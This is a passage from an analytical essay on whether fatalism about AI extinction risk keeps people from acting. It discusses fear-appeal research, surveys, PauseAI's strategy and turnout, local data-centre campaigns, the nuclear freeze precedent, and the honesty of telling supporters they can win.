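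An experiment could test whether a feeling of futility keeps people from acting on warnings of extinction by giving half the readers of each warning some evidence that campaigns work. If futility is the reason, that evidence should help the extinction message more than the jobs message. If it helps both equally, or neither, the reason is something else.

### Fear with and without something to do

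The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is the theory that most clearly predicts that frightening messages can backfire. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the person who warned them.

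A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung and hears about a clinic that helps people quit may book an appointment. If she has failed to quit five times and sees only the picture, she may change the channel. By the same logic, a talk that predicts human extinction and suggests nothing the audience can do should produce more avoidance than one that makes the same prediction but gives people a believable way to help.

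Avoidance differs somewhat from fatalism, because a fatalist may think about the danger every day, while the woman who changes the channel puts it out of her mind. In Witte's theory, doubts about the response come before the avoidance, so the warning may only frighten people who already had those doubts. To make people more fatalistic, a warning would have to lower their belief in the response, for example by emphasizing how fast AI is advancing and how rich its developers are. That is possible, but the message tests above did not establish it.

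The theory also developed around health, where people can usually carry out the whole response themselves, such as quitting smoking. One person can't halt AI development, so people warned about AI have to judge whether a group could succeed (collective efficacy) and whether their own part would matter (participative efficacy). Their confidence that they can sign a petition matters little.

Climate research gives some reason to doubt that a sense of existential threat normally stops people from acting. In *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, Uysal and colleagues report studies in Germany in which people who felt such a threat could also be willing to act. But this association does not show that the threat made people act. Activists spend a lot of time reading and talking about climate change, which may make them feel more threatened.

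Other climate studies have found that fear sometimes increases environmentally friendly behaviour and sometimes does not. Witte's theory roughly predicts this if some of the frightened people had a response they believed in and others had none. But the results would also be mixed if fear made little difference and the studies varied by chance, so they support the theory only weakly. The Extinction Rebellion members who doubted that the government would give in, but meant to protest anyway, are harder to explain with the theory. However, whether a response works depends on people's goal, and theirs may have been to strengthen the movement.

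### What people believe and what they do

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that measured estimates of AI risk but not fatalism. Attendees answered before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions, including counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees whose before and after answers were matched, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

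The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. But the wording of the question matters more here. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would go on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". In effect, they asked for the first number in the table above, the risk if nobody acts. They did not ask for the second, so an answer of 70% is compatible with any belief about what action could achieve.

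Another survey result suggests that most attendees were not fatalists. After the talk, 96% agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93%. People who thought mitigation could not work would be unlikely to want the world to prioritise it. Still, it is easy to agree that the world should act, and the survey had no question about whether attendees planned to do anything themselves.

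Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did look at what people did next, with a much larger sample and a milder threat. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 about the effects of AI and automation on work. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. They could then say whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

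The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about 3 points. If bad news about AI generally led people to give up, we might have expected the pessimistic statement to lower willingness too. However, losing a job is much less serious than extinction, and the promise of protection may have made the warning less discouraging.

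Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. The gap may be due to where the petition link appeared rather than a feeling that petitions are useless. The polling company did not let the researchers show the link when people said they would sign, so it appeared only on the final screen of a long questionnaire, when many participants probably just wanted to finish. Battiston and colleagues also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so it is not known whether the pessimistic statement changed how many people followed through.

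They contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. By then, the statements no longer affected which policies people wanted. About half said they had become politically active on the issue or would do so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. People may talk about AI even if they expect nothing to change, so these answers do not show how many thought they could affect the outcome.

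## Can PauseAI and similar campaigns convince people that they can win?

PauseAI wants governments to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. Rival powers would have to sign it, and some of the world's richest companies would have to obey it. Believing that this can happen is a lot to ask of volunteers. The fullest account of how the campaign hopes to win is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive.

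### How PauseAI expects to get a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think politicians need a reason to act more than they need information. They imagine an expert briefing a member of the European Parliament (MEP), who believes the warning but does nothing because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and none of her voters have mentioned the subject. If constituents had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing might persuade her to act. They report that a real MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaign at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

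One proposed list of conditions for a pause has five items: visible public support, agreement among elites that pausing is responsible, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI works on public support, political will and readiness for a sudden event. It mostly leaves developing the technical plan and persuading elites to experts and policy organisations.

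PauseAI is a federation of more than 15 national groups, which run their own campaigns but may not contradict a shared mission and message. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Organisers train other organisers, and the campaign expects most committed recruits to come through people they already know. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and experience of organising. If AI campaigns work the same way, some people will join before they think the campaign can win, and become more confident after joining.

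Da Rui and Fournes also call fatalism a self-fulfilling prophecy because people who think nobody can stop the race don't try to stop it, so it continues. This is true only where people's expectations are the obstacle, as when they stay at home because they expect a small march. If the American and Chinese governments would continue the race however many people marched, people who doubt that marching will bring a pause are right.

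### How many people turn up?

Only two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to its director, Joseph Miller, quoted in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI (2026) said in a press release that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

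PauseAI marched again on 21 November, from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the turnout at around 1,000 but does not say who counted. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes only "hundreds" of marchers. If the higher figure is right, turnout roughly tripled in nine months. Two weeks later, hundreds more joined a separate London march organised by Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, a British campaign against Big Tech's control of AI.

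American protests have spread widely without drawing large crowds. In July, the writer Robin Sloan saw a march in San Francisco with a turnout in the low hundreds and a banner saying that powerful AI is not inevitable. On 20 October, activists in 50 US cities and college campuses demanded a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The October protests were organised by Irreplaceable, not PauseAI. Irreplaceable is a non-profit whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions.

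Many more people have signed up than have marched. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI's campaign within days in September, after news about AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Evidently a frightening forecast doesn't stop everyone from acting. But the news also made the subject respectable, and signing up takes only a minute. Even 1,000 marchers would be at most one for every 20 people who signed up.

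Supporters can find these numbers encouraging or discouraging. Growth from two people to several hundred suggests that the movement is on the rise, but a few hundred is a tiny share of a city of nine million, which suggests that most people there don't see taking part as a priority. Campaigners who want to raise confidence have reason to talk about growth, but they can only keep doing so if the movement continues to grow.

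### Who are "we", and who is to blame?

PauseAI has some trouble with all three parts of SIMCA: identity, injustice and efficacy.

The group is broad. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes Fournes telling the February marchers that they did not agree on everything and had come out of concern for safety, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, but that they had all concluded AI should slow down. Their demands were also mixed. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) lists stronger safeguards, a global pause on frontier research, and binding citizens' assemblies in which members of the public would set policy.

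Such a coalition can gather a large crowd sooner than people who fear extinction could on their own. But its members may disagree about what counts as winning. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. An illustrator who marched because AI companies used her work without asking might be satisfied by a copyright law, and an office worker by a promise of retraining. If they then left, the campaign would be smaller, and those who stayed would have less reason to believe they could win.

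Assigning blame is even harder. Da Rui and Fournes describe the race mainly as a coordination failure, in which companies and governments keep going because they expect their rivals to. That may be accurate, but it is hard to be angry with a coordination failure. They also blame some companies for recklessness and describe a handful of labs in a race to the bottom, but they are wary of inflammatory campaigning and want a movement that appeals across party lines and doesn't oppose technology in general.

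Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* is far more direct. The group blames the government and Big Tech for copyright theft, surveillance and environmental damage, and argues that women, racialised people and trans people suffer more of the harm. This gives supporters a comparison between groups, which is where SIMCA's path from injustice to collective action usually starts. KQED reports that Irreplaceable also wants to express anger about AI. PauseAI may lose some recruits now by using calmer language, but that language makes it easier for a cautious politician, or an engineer at an AI company, to join later.

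### Why a data centre is easier to stop

If each of da Rui and Fournes's five conditions for a global pause had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3%. The true figure could be much higher because the conditions are not independent. Public support makes politicians bolder, and one government's commitment makes it easier for the next to follow. But a supporter still has to believe that a long chain of events could happen, most of them in places where she cannot vote.

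She will also see few partial wins. If one country stopped alone, developers elsewhere could continue, which is why da Rui and Fournes reject a unilateral pause. A treaty would be a visible victory, but nobody would see the catastrophe it prevented. Sceptics could say that nothing would have happened anyway, just as many people concluded after 1 January 2000 that the millennium bug had been a fuss about nothing. The movement would then have to defend a pause whose drawbacks were plain to everyone.

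Miller disagrees that the goal is so difficult. He told Foot that a pause is easier than tackling climate change because nobody has to stop using energy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." He has a point about ordinary people, who would give up only products they don't have yet, but AI companies would give up far more. They are few, rich and easy to organise, which by Olson's logic gives them an advantage over the billions of people a pause would protect.

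People who oppose a local data centre have a much simpler task. They know which building they want to stop and which officials can refuse permission, and they can see whether it gets built. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states are campaigning against data centres. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a project, and the project did not go ahead. Campaigners in other towns can cite that result when they ask people to sign.

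These campaigns may be growing for reasons other than people's belief that they can win. Residents have a direct interest in the outcome because they expect higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on their water supply, all of which are close in place and time. Taking part may also require only a signature or an evening at the town hall, so 1,800 names on a petition are not fairly compared with 300 people who spent a Saturday marching across London. Any of these differences could produce a larger turnout even if both groups were equally confident of winning.

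The wins are also less impressive than they look. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who gives up in one county can build in another. Such a move gives the first county's residents what they wanted, but a campaign for a global pause would gain much less from it.

### Near harms or extinction first?

One strategy is to start with harms that people already feel. The message tests support this, and Britain's Online Safety Act is a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped produce a law that covers much more than the kind of content she saw. On this view, people who organise over jobs or children's use of chatbots will create the regulators and habits of protest that a pause would later need.

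PauseAI has tried a version of this with its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses employment to start conversations about catastrophe. Da Rui and Fournes report that in France the campaign led to three simultaneous demonstrations, more than 70 personal testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. They also say that people who came to the February march over current harms supported a pause by the closing assembly. That is encouraging, but the account comes from the organisers and describes people who had just spent an afternoon marching with them.

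The case for talking about extinction from the start is that people's concerns determine which policies will satisfy them. Taxing companies that replace workers or limiting data centres' water use would not stop anyone from building a superintelligent system. If the public has heard only about jobs, the government can offer a jobs policy and the pressure will fade. Critics of mass campaigning add that AI companies might turn a vague demand for control to their own advantage, for example by supporting a licensing system that shuts out competitors and exempts their own research.

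Talking plainly about extinction can also persuade some audiences. ControlAI, a small policy organisation, has used this approach to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. In September, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026), more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. Politicians whose job includes national security may respond differently from members of the public who are handed a leaflet.

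The evidence favours beginning with nearer harms when talking to strangers. It does not show that people who join for that reason will stay to campaign for a pause, so a campaign that takes this route has to bring up extinction fairly soon, or it may build a large movement for something else.

### The nuclear freeze

Activists have built a mass movement before to demand that rival countries halt an arms race. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) urges campaigners to learn from the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments against single weapons and often asked one side to act alone. Forsberg's demand took one sentence to explain and applied to both sides, which weakened the objection that the other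 side would race ahead.

The movement also found local votes that its members could win. In 1980 activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% of voters supported it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later proposals passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. Small-town supporters who had no part in negotiations with Moscow could help win a local vote and read about it the next morning. In June 1982 an estimated one million people rallied in New York. Unions, retired admirals and Catholic bishops backed the freeze.

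The nuclear freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983, but Reagan opposed it and won re-election by a landslide the following year. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that scrapped a class of missiles. Historians still argue over how much credit belongs to the protesters and how much to the two leaders.

The precedent is good evidence that a simple demand made of both sides can attract a mass movement within about two years, and weaker evidence that such a movement gets what it asks for. AI campaigners also start from a worse position in some ways. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Verification would also be harder, because satellites could count many of the missiles, but inspectors would need to know what private companies were running on their chips.

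Campaigners can still copy the local votes in Massachusetts. PauseAI France has asked candidates in municipal elections to sign AI safety pledges, which gives volunteers a result within weeks. Like the Massachusetts ballots, the pledges do not bind the US or Chinese governments.

### When the companies ask to slow down

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to call for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios reported that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his call.

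These calls may well make a pause seem more attainable. People who thought the companies would never accept limits now have a reason to reconsider, and worried employees can see that some of their colleagues agree with them. This is an inference, since no study has yet shown that the calls changed anyone's confidence. The calls could also reduce participation. Some people may decide that the experts are already handling the problem, and others may suspect a marketing stunt, a reaction that Miller told Foot was understandable.

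The companies have moved towards PauseAI's position without accepting its demand. The February marchers wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Campaigners can truthfully tell supporters that the industry's position has shifted, but they have no evidence that their march caused the shift.

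### Is it honest to tell people they can win?

If confidence makes people act, campaigners have a motive to exaggerate their chances. Volunteers might then give up evenings, savings or careers for a goal the organisers privately think they are unlikely to reach. They may also stop trusting the campaign when the promised victory doesn't come. A movement depends heavily on trust when it warns people about a danger they can't see.

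Fournes writes that he is at least 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years if it had ten times the resources. Even if this estimate is right, a hurried reader might mistake it for an 80% chance of a pause. If such a movement had a 10% chance of getting a pause, the combined chance would be 8%, assuming PauseAI got the resources. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the movement's value depends on their other arguments, but they also call their work "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years", which is a much bolder claim.

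Campaigners also can't justify exaggeration by arguing that optimism is self-fulfilling. Suppose a pause has a 2% chance if everyone thinks it is hopeless and a 10% chance if everyone thinks it is likely. Telling people it is likely would improve the odds, but the claim would still be false. A campaigner could instead say that the chance is small and grows when more people join.

She can also report progress and explain how it could matter. In 2025, for example, 60 politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. News coverage revealed that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google might have done this anyway, so the campaigner cannot claim that the letter caused it. She can still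 say that PauseAI asked for more openness and some followed, and that early testing gives the institute a chance to find a danger while there is still time to delay the release.
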